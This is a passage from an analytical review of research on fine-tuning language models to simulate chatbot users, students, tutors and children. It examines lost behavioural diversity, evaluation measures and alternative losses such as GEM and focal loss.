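Slingshot AI wanted to know whether the simulator could predict which chatbots would fail with real users. GPT-5 looked for faults in real and simulated sessions with 14 chatbots. The table gives the correlation between real and simulated fault rates across the chatbots, and the KL divergence between the real and simulated mixes of faults.

| Who plays the user | Correlation | KL divergence |
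|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.484 | 1.566 |
| Kimi-K2, prompted | 0.564 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| After one repair round | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After two rounds | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After three rounds | 0.781 | 0.148 |

The fine-tuned simulators found faults in 3.07 to 3.31 percent of chatbot messages, close to the 3.02 percent in real sessions, while prompted models found them in 0.98 to 2.54 percent. But the average did not show that, before the repair, the simulator trained on 160,000 sessions was no better than prompted Llama at predicting which chatbots had more faults, and that its mix of faults was further from the real one.

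The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 chatbots. Rough 95 percent intervals run from 0 to 0.83 after SFT, from 0.15 to 0.87 for prompted Llama, and from 0.51 to 0.94 after two repair rounds. The improvement after repair is promising but not firmly established, and the data give no basis for claiming that SFT made the predictions worse than prompting did.

It is also unclear whether more varied wording caused the improvement. Prompted Llama had the lowest D-2 of any simulator, but its correlation was still higher than that of GPT-4o, whose D-2 was close to the human level. Between the first and second repair rounds, D-2 fell slightly while the correlation rose from 0.685 to 0.818. The repair may have improved something these word counts do not measure, such as when a user objects or loses patience.

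The fault labels are another weakness. In a check on 100 real sessions, a human annotator agreed with only 45.2 percent of the faults GPT-5 flagged, although GPT-5 missed 14.3 percent of those the annotator found. The false alarms were mostly in subjective categories such as flattery and lack of empathy. Because GPT-5 labelled both the real and simulated sessions, a chatbot whose style regularly triggered false alarms would have a high fault rate in both. That could raise the correlation even if the simulated users were unrealistic.

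Zhu and colleagues also tried to reproduce a trial with real users. The company had trained three chatbots to have fewer faults, but the training had not worked as intended. For this test, they used the simulator from SFT, before any repair.

| Chatbot | Simulated fault rate, before and after | Real fault rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A, based on Qwen | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B, based on Llama | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
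| C, based on GPT | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

Chatbot C's fault rate rose in simulation but fell in reality, although the researchers describe all three chatbots as moving in the same direction in both. All three simulated increases were statistically significant, but only chatbot A's real change was. Despite its narrow wording, the simulator would still have given the company a useful warning about chatbot A. The trial did not include the repaired simulators, so it cannot show whether the repair would have improved the predictions for the other two chatbots.

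## Other models trained on transcripts: narrower in some ways, closer to people in others

Fine-tuning made DIAL's simulated users act more like real ones, but left their wording less varied. Researchers who fine-tuned models to play students, tutors, other chatbot users, and children with their parents also found gains on some measures and losses on others. Their results are hard to rank because each study tests for different kinds of narrowing.

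### Sameness across speakers and situations

Scarlatos and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1,147 online maths lessons and tested them on 382 others. At each point in a test lesson, the model read the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next turn. The larger fine-tuned model made the same move as the real student 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for prompted GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The prompted models asked for information too often, and too rarely went off topic or simply acknowledged what the tutor had said.

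But counting matches can give a collapsed model a high score, as it did when guessing the tutors' moves in the first section. If students answer a maths question in 75 percent of their turns, a model that always did so would match more turns than the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned students' overall mix of moves is better evidence in their favour, because it came much closer to the real students' mix.

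Those simulated students still behaved much alike, whether the real student was terse, talkative or helpless. This may be partly because the models had no information about a student at the start of a lesson, and every method did poorly on early turns. But by the middle of a lesson the history included examples of how the student wrote, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

Perczel and colleagues gave each simulated student an identity by including an ID for that student's project in the prompt for each training conversation. To simulate a particular student, they reused the ID and added a summary of what the student had revealed about themselves. Staff at the tutoring company judged that the simulated students talked about their background and interests much as the real ones had.

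Fine-tuning also moved the model's averages closer to those of real students. In conversations with GPT-4, an untuned student model wrote 66 words and asked 1.9 questions per turn, while real students wrote 26 words and asked 0.4. However, a model can match these averages and still lack variety, and it can only use an ID to imitate a student who was in the training data.

A model can also respond too uniformly to different situations. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, trace one such fault to how researchers prepare training data. Developers often want to test a chatbot against a certain type of user, such as a frustrated one. A common method is to label each recorded conversation by how it ended, such as "ends frustrated", and fine-tune the user simulator with that label in its prompt. But the label depends partly on what the original chatbot did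 later in the conversation.

Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends one of two shoes at random. 80 percent of customers buy the first when they see it but only 20 percent buy the second, so half the recorded conversations end in a purchase. A simulator that draws its labels at that rate will buy half the time, even from a better chatbot that always recommends the first shoe and would sell it to 80 percent of real customers.

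In an experiment with four shopping assistants, 8 to 13 percent of real users became frustrated with each one. Simulated users labelled "ends frustrated" became frustrated 75 to 78 percent of the time with every assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues then replaced the label with a description of the user as impatient, and had the simulator update the user's mood at every turn. Frustration now ranged from 10 percent with a sympathetic assistant to 39 percent with a dry, long-winded one. The similar rates in the first simulation therefore came from the labels, and even a perfectly trained model would have produced them.

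### Repetition and stock phrases

Pal Chowdhury, Rooein and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDial*, fine-tuned seven open models on 800 geometry lessons that experienced maths teachers had taught to a student played by Gemini. For each turn, the models had to choose one of 16 teaching moves, decide what to highlight on the diagram, and write what the teacher would say. Fine-tuning raised the largest vision model's F1 for the choice of move, averaged over all 16, from 13 to 31 percent. Copying a random turn from the dataset scored 13 percent. The average gives rare moves as much weight as common ones, so a model that chose only one or two moves could not have reached 31 percent.

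The wording was less impressive. Two researchers read 100 of the fine-tuned replies and found them sometimes formulaic, with phrases such as "That's right" and "Not exactly". But the training data was formulaic too. Teachers wrote only 22.5 percent of their turns themselves and otherwise picked a suggestion from one of three language models. They chose to give positive feedback in 53 percent of turns, and the prompt for those suggestions included "Good job!" and "That's right!" as examples. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues print one lesson in which two consecutive teacher turns begin with "That's right!" The fine-tuned tutors may therefore be imitating their training data correctly. Counting these phrases in the lessons and in the models' output would test this.

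*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, the October 2026 paper that introduced the simulator UserLM-2.0, compares repetition with a human baseline. The researchers took 2,000 users' goals from WildChat and split each into one to seven pieces of information. Each simulator pursued every goal in four conversations with the same chatbot. A turn is "empty" if it mentions none of the goal's pieces of information. A conversation fails the quality check if the user copies the goal word for word, copies one of their own earlier turns, or starts talking like the assistant. All figures are percentages.

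| Who plays the user | Turns that only repeat information | Empty turns | Conversations passing the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 33.3 | 6.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 45.1 | 3.6 | 99.3 |
| USP, after SFT | 20.4 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| UserLM-8B, after SFT | 24.0 | 31.2 | 47.6 |
| SFTUser-14B, after SFT | 10.3 | 31.8 | 55.5 |
| UserLM-2.0 after SFT only | 31.8 | 18.6 | 75.9 |
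| UserLM-2.0, final version | 33.0 | 4.3 | 89.8 |

None of the simulators trained only with SFT repeated information more often than people did. Empty turns explain some of this, since a user who goes off topic has fewer turns left to repeat anything. But even among turns that mentioned part of the goal, 35 percent of UserLM-8B's turns and 36 percent of real users' turns only repeated information. SFT simulators did worse on the quality check, failing it in 24 to 54 percent of conversations, compared with 12 percent for real users. The check covers three faults, so its pass rate does not show how much of the difference is literal repetition. When repeating information, people may use new words while these models reuse the old ones.

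Empty turns were three to seven times as common among the SFT simulators as among people. (HumanLM-Opinion, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had even more, at 50.5 percent.) Since people seldom produce empty turns, the excess could come from SFT spreading probability too widely, as the forward KL argument predicts. It could also be narrowing, if the empty turns repeat the same few remarks.

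Fine-tuning can also reduce repetition. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of five Pythia base models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 10,000 conversations from each of three datasets. They then measured the type-token ratio (TTR) of every reply. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Dataset | TTR before fine-tuning | TTR after | TTR of the dataset's own replies |
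|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.25–0.33 | 0.51–0.78 | 0.82 |
| Open Assistant | 0.27–0.37 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.73 |
| ShareGPT | 0.26–0.37 | 0.40–0.55 | 0.65 |

The ratio more than doubled on Dolly, roughly doubled on Open Assistant, and rose by about half on ShareGPT. These increases mostly reflect how badly the base models did. They had never learned to answer a question, and their replies tended to keep reusing the words of the prompt. Any difference in reply length would also affect the ratio. Even after fine-tuning, no model's replies were as varied as those it had trained on. Chen and colleagues also used replies written in the role of an assistant, and ChatGPT wrote the ones in ShareGPT, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about transcripts of human conversation. The ratio is also calculated for each reply separately, so it cannot show whether different replies were alike.

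### Behaviour that fine-tuning restores or loses

*Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) provides the clearest case of a fine-tuned model recovering human behaviour. Bunzeck and Padovani compared recordings of young children and their caregivers with dialogues that GPT-4 had written for children of set ages. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on about 5 percent of the examples made from the recordings. A parser sorted every utterance into one of nine types, and the table shows the percentages for three of them. Fragments have no predicate ("more juice"), and complex utterances have at least two.

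| Source of the dialogue | Fragments | Imperatives | Complex utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, children up to 3 | 46.0 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| Real, children over 3 | 39.3 | 8.7 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4, written for age 2 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4, written for age 5 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 39.4 | 10.9 | 8.6 |

Across all nine types, the total variation distance between the two groups of real dialogues was about 10 percent. The fine-tuned model's dialogues were 9 to 11 percent away from each group, so by this measure they were about as close to the real dialogues as the two groups were to each other. GPT-4's dialogues for ages two and five were 42 and 55 percent away from the matching group. Their vocabulary was much closer to real speech, so a test based only on type-token ratios would have missed most of this difference.

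Bunzeck and Padovani call this a pilot study, and the sampling settings are also a reason for caution. They used a temperature of 1.2 because lower settings made the dialogues too repetitive, and at 0.8 some consisted of a single repeated word. A temperature above 1 raises the probability of rare words above what the model learned, so training alone did not produce the match with the human figures. A dialogue of one repeated word could also count as a series of fragments, which would bring the model's figure for fragments closer to the human one.

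In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz and colleagues also fine-tuned a simulator on WildChat without labels, which is the plainest form of SFT on transcripts. Its conversations averaged 3.55 user turns, compared with 4.31 for real users. Shorter conversations leave fewer chances for any given behaviour, so the table's third column estimates how often real users would show each behaviour if they had stopped equally early. The estimate assumes the behaviour is equally likely in every turn. The figures are percentages of conversations.

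| Behaviour | Real users | Real users, if conversations were shorter | Simulator after SFT | Prompted simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining a request step by step | 48.4 | 42 | 32.3 | 18–20 |
| Implicitly accepting an answer | 20.6 | 17 | 10.9 | 7–10 |
| Playfulness | 7.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Complaints | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Pushback | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.1–1.5 |

The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the prompted ones on every row, but still fell short. Brevity explains most of the missing complaints and all of the missing pushback, but not the halving of playfulness or the drops in the two most common behaviours. Rarity alone does not predict what this simulator lost, since pushback was the rarest of the five behaviours and was best preserved. The chatbot may also have had some influence, because the simulated users talked to a model fine-tuned on WildChat's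 assistant replies rather than the chatbots the real users talked to.

After fine-tuning, the geometry tutors highlighted lines on the diagram less often than teachers, who did so in roughly a quarter of their turns. In a separate test of whether to highlight a line, Qwen3-VL-8B did so 2.2 times as often as the teachers before fine-tuning and 0.8 times as often afterwards. These ratios are recall divided by precision, both of which Pal Chowdhury and colleagues report.

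Students' mistakes are harder to reproduce. When a real student in the maths lessons made an error, the fine-tuned models made the same one 7 to 8 percent of the time. The prompted models did so 1 to 3 percent of the time, except for one prompted model that had read a summary of the lesson in advance. Low scores are partly unavoidable, because even a perfect imitator could not guess which mistake a student was about to make. But Scarlatos and colleagues found that the prompted models mostly answered correctly, so fine-tuning seems to have restored some of the errors that prompting left out.

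### What UserLM-2.0 changed

Naous and colleagues trained the original UserLM with SFT alone. It matched real users' behaviour better than most prompted models, but it used a much narrower vocabulary and tended to lose track of what the user was supposed to want. UserLM-2.0 begins with the same kind of SFT but uses only conversations with at least two user turns, which leaves fewer than 200,000, compared with 343,951 for the original. The SFT version of UserLM-2.0 still had far fewer empty turns than UserLM-8B. Removing the one-turn conversations may have helped, but the test goals also came from longer conversations, which favours a model trained on those.

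The second stage is reinforcement learning. The simulator holds whole conversations with a chatbot and receives the reward

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 1 or 0, from the check described above, and a conversation that fails it gets no reward. Coverage is the share of the goal's pieces that the simulated user has mentioned, as scored by a judge model. The judge is given a detailed version of the goal and the simulator a vaguer one, so the simulator cannot get full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator rates the user's turns as more likely real than simulated. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once the goal is complete and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too early. The researchers retrain the discriminator every 25 steps, using recent conversations for half of its examples and older ones for the rest,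 so that the simulator cannot easily return to an old exploit.

After this stage, average coverage rose from 76 to 88 percent, compared with 96 percent for real users. Empty turns fell from 18.6 to 4.3 percent, slightly below the human rate. The paper's main result is the share of "valid" conversations, which must end properly, pass the quality check, cover at least 80 percent of the goal, and be classified as human by at least one of three discriminators. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2 percent of the time, up from 27.8 percent after SFT, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator and 80.2 percent for real users.

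The gain in naturalness depends on the rule that convincing one of the three discriminators is enough. The next table gives each discriminator's average score, in percent. A higher score means the conversation looks more human.

| Discriminator | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this simulator's own output | 25.3 | 9.4 |
| Trained on output from many simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 |
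| Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text | 50.7 | 59.2 |
| Share convincing at least one | 68.2 | 71.8 |

Two of the three discriminators detected the final model more easily than the SFT version. The score dropped most on the discriminator that had specialised in this simulator's habits, which suggests that reinforcement learning made those habits more consistent. The claim in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that the second stage did not sacrifice naturalness is therefore overstated. The discriminators also scored one conversation at a time, so the scores do not show whether the four conversations about the same goal differed.

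The simulator that had learned to exploit a fixed discriminator collapsed more obviously. It settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns. Only 11.3 percent of its conversations passed any of the three discriminators, compared with 42 percent without any reward for naturalness.

### Why the results differ

Whether more or less variety is an improvement depends on the starting model. Pythia's base models were already repetitive, so almost any training on finished replies would have widened their vocabulary. Assistants start above the human level on some measures. In GPT-4's dialogues for ages five and up, both the children and the adults spoke in long, complete sentences, and in Liu and colleagues' earlier comparison, the prompted simulators used a more varied vocabulary than real users. Fine-tuning such a model on casual messages should narrow its vocabulary, and this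 goes too far only if the vocabulary falls below the human level, as UserLM's did.

Some measures of diversity do not measure what their names suggest. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that prompting causes a collapse in behavioural diversity, citing a fall in entropy from 1.04 in real conversations to 0.728 in simulated ones. But this is the entropy of a judge model's scores for how well each conversation fits a description of the user. A simulator that followed a thousand different descriptions perfectly would get the same score every time, so its entropy would be zero even if no two of its conversations were alike.

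| Description given to the simulator | Real conversations | Prompted simulator | Simulator fine-tuned with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and goal | 1.04 | 0.728 | 1.646 |
| Thinking style and skills | 1.10 | 0.636 | 1.281 |
| Summary of the whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.927 | 1.344 |

The prompted simulator's low entropy when given a personality and goal means it followed its instructions very consistently. When it was given summaries instead, its entropy was higher than that of real conversations. The fine-tuned simulators' high entropy is not good evidence of human variety either. When they were given a personality and goal, the judge scored their match to the description at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.89 for the real conversations the descriptions came from, so some of the spread probably comes from failing to follow the description.

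The effect of the amount of data is harder to assess. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 0 to 800 lessons in steps of 200 and found the biggest improvement from the first 200. By 800, the choice of teaching move had stopped improving, although the wording was still getting closer to the teachers'. Together with the child-adult pilot, this suggests that a model can pick up the general manner of a group of speakers from fairly little data. Their experiment does not test the pattern in DIAL, where the wording became less varied only after 40,000 sessions.

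The results also depend on whether researchers judge a simulator against a whole population or look at each speaker and situation separately. The child-adult study pools every family, and the closest matches to real students come from pooling every lesson. The simulated students' uniformity appeared only when researchers looked at individuals, and the problem with the "ends frustrated" label appeared only when they compared chatbots.

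Splitting the data can also reveal too much variation. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a simulator trained with labels from finished conversations on shopping assistants it had never encountered. Real users wrote about 12 words per turn to both a wordy expert and a very terse assistant, while simulated users wrote 9 to the expert and 25 to the terse assistant. The variance in simulated users' total word count was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six or more turns. The paper calls this "controllability collapse", but it differs from mode collapse because the simulated users varied from one another far more than real people did. Even so, simulated users refined their requests in only 9 to 13 percent of conversations with these two assistants, compared with 32 to 41 percent for real users.

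## Why training loses rare behaviours

Cross-entropy training reproduces the mix of replies that humans give only under ideal conditions. Real projects have one recorded reply per context, a limited number of conversations, and a starting model that already favours some replies. Each of these can narrow the model's behaviour in a different way.

### One recorded reply per context

A model gives every possible next move j a score z_j, then converts the scores to probabilities:

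p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_i).

If the recorded move is k, the loss is −ln p_k, which equals −z_k + ln Σ exp(z_i). Differentiating with respect to each score gives

∂loss/∂z_j = p_j − y_j,

where y_j is 1 for the recorded move and 0 for the others. Training changes the scores in the opposite direction, so the recorded move gains 1 − p_k and every alternative loses an amount equal to its own probability.

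If the same context appeared many times with different human replies, these changes would cancel out once the model gave each reply as often as humans do. But two conversations rarely share the same history beyond the first few turns. Each epoch (a full pass through the data) therefore pushes the model toward the same recorded reply, and the push stops only when that reply's probability reaches 1. Li and colleagues describe this as a transfer of probability with no natural stopping point.

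The table shows, in percentages, how a model that starts with the human mixture changes in a context where the recorded tutor happened to give praise. Each epoch makes one step of size 1 on the four scores.

| Epochs | Question | Hint | Praise | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 26 | 22 | 43 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 74 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 2 |

Large models can memorise their fine-tuning examples thoroughly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training updates fixed and varied how often the examples repeated. After one epoch on 51,200 examples of written-out reasoning, Olmo3-7B's most likely next token matched the one in the training example 76 percent of the time. After 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, it matched every time. The loss on unseen examples kept rising with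 repetition, meaning that the model's probabilities fitted new text less well. Yet its accuracy on maths and science questions rose from 17 to 39 percent, partly because it finished its answers more often. A developer who chose the number of epochs by task accuracy could therefore end up with a model that imitates poorly.

However, memorisation alone does not make rare behaviour disappear. The recorded tutors joked in 10 percent of contexts, so a model that memorised every reply would also joke in 10 percent of them. But it would lose variety within each context, because it would give the same reply every time.

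The effect of memorisation in new contexts is less clear. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) mixed 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data, then trained models with a loss that adds pressure to memorise. As the pressure increased, accuracy on those questions rose, while accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. In sample outputs from a small GPT-2 model, answers to the memorised questions became fixed, while answers to the others changed little. Memorisation can therefore stay confined to the training examples, at least for short factual questions. In conversation, a new context often resembles several old ones, so false certainty may spread more easily.

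### Behaviour the sample misses

If people do something in 1 percent of turns, the chance that it is absent from 20 independent examples is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. Even a dataset with 100,000 turns may contain only 20 that resemble a particular situation, such as a student giving up halfway through a problem on fractions.

Turns from the same speaker are not independent. Suppose one tutor in a hundred tells jokes and the others never do. A dataset of 2,000 turns from 20 tutors would still have an 82 percent chance of containing no jokes, because that chance depends on the number of tutors. Recording more lessons with the same 20 tutors would not reduce it.

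Small samples contain too few kinds of behaviour. If people had 50 behaviours that each made up 1 percent of turns, a sample of 20 turns would miss about 41 of them. Each behaviour would still average 1 percent across many samples, because it would make up at least 5 percent of the examples in the 18 percent of samples that included it. A model that copied one of those samples would overuse the behaviour.

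Small samples also have lower entropy, on average, than the distribution they come from. The tutors' mixture of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent has an entropy of 1.28 nats, but samples of 20 turns average about 1.20. A model that matched such a sample perfectly would therefore be slightly less varied than the tutors on average, even though cross-entropy training had worked as intended.

### Slow learning of rare behaviour

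Common behaviour also has more influence on training. Averaging the gradient over many examples gives

average push on move j = h_j − p_j,

where h_j is the human frequency of the move. The push on a behaviour that people show in 40 percent of turns can be as large as 0.4, but for a 1 percent behaviour it can never exceed 0.01.

Suppose a model starts out using a common behaviour and a rare one, each at a hundredth of its human rate. If each update adds the average push to a behaviour's score and the other scores stay fixed, the common behaviour reaches half its human rate after about 12 updates, and the rare one after about 460. If training stops between those points, the model will have learned the common behaviour but not the rare one. The ratio will differ in real training, because popular optimisers rescale the updates, and behaviours that share wording can be learned together.

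Zhang and Emami also found that frequent sequences were easier to memorise than rare ones. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the negative log-probability of a sequence's ending was about 4.4 lower for frequent sequences than for rare ones. Some of this gap may arise because rare sequences contain less predictable words, rather than because the model encountered them less often.

Slow learning leaves a behaviour too rare only if the starting model already used it too little. A model that initially joked too often would keep doing so, because it would also be slow to learn to joke less. Factors other than frequency also matter, since Tennenholtz and colleagues' simulator preserved pushback better than four more common behaviours.

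### Forgetting what pretraining taught

A base model was trained on text with far more ways of praising, joking and disagreeing than any set of transcripts contains. What it learned from that text could fill the gaps in a small sample, but fine-tuning may erode it. Li and colleagues give the example of training on the sentence "I like coffee". The update lowers the score of "tea" along with those of nonsensical words, although the speaker might easily have said "tea". Because a network uses the same parameters for many contexts, an update in one conversation can also weaken alternatives in others.

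Losing a behaviour is harmful only where people would have used it. For example, a tutoring model improves when it becomes less likely to answer a student with a recipe. The training data alone can't show which losses matter, because a reply that tutors give once in a thousand lessons may be missing from the sample, just like a reply they never give.

In the *DIAL* study, simulated users' wording became less varied when the training data grew beyond 40,000 sessions, which offers a rough test of these explanations. More data should reduce the problems of missing examples and slow learning, and the model was trained on each session only once, so it had no repeated examples to memorise. Forgetting fits the result better, because more updates can move the model further from its starting point. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure forgetting, and the drop in variety may partly reflect longer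 sessions.

### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript records what people said, but usually not who they were, what they could see or what they already knew. Suppose one tutor in ten makes a joke in half of their turns, and the other nine never do. A model that learned only the overall rate would joke in 5 percent of turns, whichever tutor it was meant to imitate.

Of the human tutors' ten-turn lessons, 90 percent would contain no jokes and 9.5 percent would contain at least three. For the average model, the figures would be 60 and 1.2 percent. Its lessons would resemble those of ten tutors who all joke now and then, rather than those of one funny tutor and nine serious ones.

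An ideal model would avoid this without being told who was speaking. The probability of a whole conversation is

P(conversation) = Σ P(speaker) × P(conversation given speaker),

and a model can reproduce it one turn at a time by using the history to work out who the speaker probably is. In the first turn, it would joke 5 percent of the time. If it did joke, it would continue as the funny tutor and joke in half of the remaining turns. After three turns without a joke, the chance that it was playing the funny tutor would have fallen to 1.4 percent, and the chance of a joke in the next turn to 0.7 percent. Over many lessons, it would produce one funny tutor in ten. Missing information about the speaker therefore does not change the optimum, provided that the input includes enough of the history.

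Mixing tutors in the training data makes the optimum harder to learn. Once the history has revealed the speaker, using that information lowers the expected loss by 0.13 nats per turn in this example, or about 0.004 nats per token in a 30-token turn. A model can therefore reach a good loss without learning to tell the tutors apart. This could help explain why Scarlatos and colleagues' simulated students behaved alike even when the history showed how a particular student wrote. Perczel and colleagues' student IDs make the task easier by supplying the identity directly.

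Some information never appears in the history. If a tutor says "look at line three" because the student's worksheet has a mistake there, a model that can't see the worksheet can only guess which line to mention. Ideally, it would name each line as often as tutors do, so its output would be as varied as theirs but often wrong. Lowering the temperature would then favour remarks that fit any worksheet.

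Information missing from the transcript can also encourage repetition. A supporter on a video call may keep asking questions because the other person looks upset. A model trained on the transcript cannot see the person's face, but it can learn that one question often follows another. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions, call this the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) suggests that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover earlier actions from its input. Transcripts always meet the second condition because they include the speaker's previous turns.

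That paper found that consecutive actions were even more strongly correlated in the imitators than in the experts. An exact imitator would match the experts' correlation, so the excess is a learning failure. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reports that earlier researchers had encountered the same problem with steering and braking. It also proves that preventing the problem requires practice in the environment, where the imitator experiences the results of its own actions.

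### Changing the loss

If a particular cause is responsible for the narrowing, a loss designed to counter it should restore some variety. Li and colleagues took an early step with Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), which changes how much each alternative loses when the recorded reply gains. It uses a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, s, made by raising each one to the power 1/β and rescaling:

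GEM loss = −ln p_k + Σ s_j × ln p_j.

Training treats s as fixed when it calculates the gradient. The first term contributes p_j − y_j, as in ordinary SFT, and the second contributes s_j − p_j. They add up to s_j − y_j, so the sharpened probabilities replace the original ones in the gradient.

Li and colleagues set β to 0.7, which makes s equal to 46, 31, 17 and 6 percent for the tutors' mixture. If the recorded reply is praise, the score for a joke falls by 0.06 instead of 0.10, while the score for a question falls by 0.46 instead of 0.40. This protects unlikely replies better. As β approaches zero, only the most likely reply's score falls, and the transfer stops once the recorded reply becomes the most likely.

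The drawback of this protection is that, with unlimited data, GEM settles on a flatter mixture than the human one, here 36, 29, 22 and 13 percent. Sampling from that model at a temperature of 0.7 would restore the human proportions exactly. Raising the temperature of an ordinary model might therefore give part of the extra variety that GEM shows at temperature 1. Li and colleagues argue that GEM is better than raising the temperature after training, because a higher temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Klypa and Cherednichenko add that real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the two methods produce different models.

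The effect of a sharpened loss also depends on how researchers use it. The extra term that Zhang and Emami use to increase memorisation has the same gradient as GEM, but with β at 0.1 and the result multiplied by ten. The two findings may be compatible, since a loss can quickly make the recorded answer the most likely and still leave some probability for the alternatives. But it is risky to infer how varied a model's output will be from the formula alone.

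Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on answers that other language models had written. The average entropy of its next-token probabilities was 0.42 after ordinary SFT with cross-entropy and 0.76 after GEM. Variety between replies to the same question, measured as 100 minus Self-BLEU, was 73.6 for the base model when prompted with five examples of how to answer. It was only slightly lower after cross-entropy training, at 71.1, and was 75.4 after GEM. The examples had probably already narrowed the base model's replies by showing it the task, so larger drops in other studies may partly reflect a model learning what kind of answer to give.

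### Testing neglect and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose that SFT narrows output both because models neglect uncommon patterns in the training data and because they forget what they learned in pretraining. They treat GEM as a remedy for forgetting. For neglect, they use focal loss, which came from image recognition:

focal loss = −(1 − p_k)^γ × ln p_k.

The added factor reduces the loss on tokens that the model already predicts well. For a single recorded answer, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

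g(p_k) = (1 − p_k)^γ − γ × p_k × (1 − p_k)^(γ−1) × ln p_k.

With γ at 3, the value they chose, g is 1.29 when the recorded token has a probability of 10 percent, 0.38 at 50 percent and 0.004 at 90 percent. Training therefore does very little to make a likely token even likelier.

The paper's method, Tempered Focal loss (TOFU), combines the two. Its loss is −g(p_k) × β × ln s_k, and its gradient is g(p_k) × (s_j − y_j). The weight g is calculated from the original probabilities p and stays fixed during differentiation. Calculating it from the sharpened probabilities s would give too much weight to tokens that the model considers extremely unlikely.

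They trained six models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers written by a language model. In one test, each model wrote ten continuations for each of 100 short stories. In another, it answered each of 129 short questions ten times. The table gives the average Self-BLEU for two of the models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more variety.

| Training | Mistral-12B, stories | Mistral-12B, questions | Qwen-3-8B, stories | Qwen-3-8B, questions |
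|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 12.7 | 24.9 | 31.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 44.5 | 22.3 | 44.9 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 29.3 | 16.4 | 29.2 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 24.1 |

Cross-entropy training reduced variety in every case except Qwen-3-8B on stories. That model had already had further training and tended to reason step by step instead of continuing the story. Its replies were therefore unusually alike before SFT, which made them slightly more varied. On the short questions, SFT reduced the variety of its replies, as it did for the other models.

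Not all of the untrained models' variety was useful. A judge model rated the quality of Mistral-12B's stories at 3.9 out of 5 before training, 4.8 after cross-entropy training and 4.6 after TOFU. When asked ten times for a joke, the cross-entropy version told one about a chicken at a séance four times and one about scientists distrusting atoms three times. The TOFU version told a wider variety of jokes, but several made no sense, such as one claiming that firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

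Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that the gains from focal loss and GEM support their two explanations. The results are consistent with this but do not isolate either cause. Focal loss gives extra weight to tokens that the model assigns low probability. These tokens may be common in the data but not yet learned, or they may be mistakes. Focal loss also puts less pressure on the model to become more confident in its predictions, so it would reduce memorisation too.

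Focal loss also pushes a model towards more variety than the data contains, even when training has not narrowed its output. Suppose human tutors joke in 10 percent of turns. With unlimited data and γ at 3, the loss is lowest when the model jokes in about 35 percent of turns. GEM's optimum also spreads probability more evenly than the data does. Either loss could therefore counteract narrowing from almost any source, so its success would not show what caused the narrowing.

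There is also little evidence that GEM restored variety by preserving knowledge in general. In Li and colleagues' experiment, average scores on six standard benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy, which suggests less forgetting with GEM. But in Klypa and Cherednichenko's study, average accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, differed by only 0.3 points between cross-entropy, focal loss, GEM and TOFU, while variety differed greatly. A model may retain factual knowledge but lose different ways of phrasing answers, and a multiple-choice test would not detect that loss.

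Self-BLEU is a poor guide to rare behaviour. A more direct way to test whether training neglects rare behaviours would be to add a recognisable behaviour to 1 percent of the training replies, train a model with each loss, and count how often each model produces it.

### From instructions to conversations

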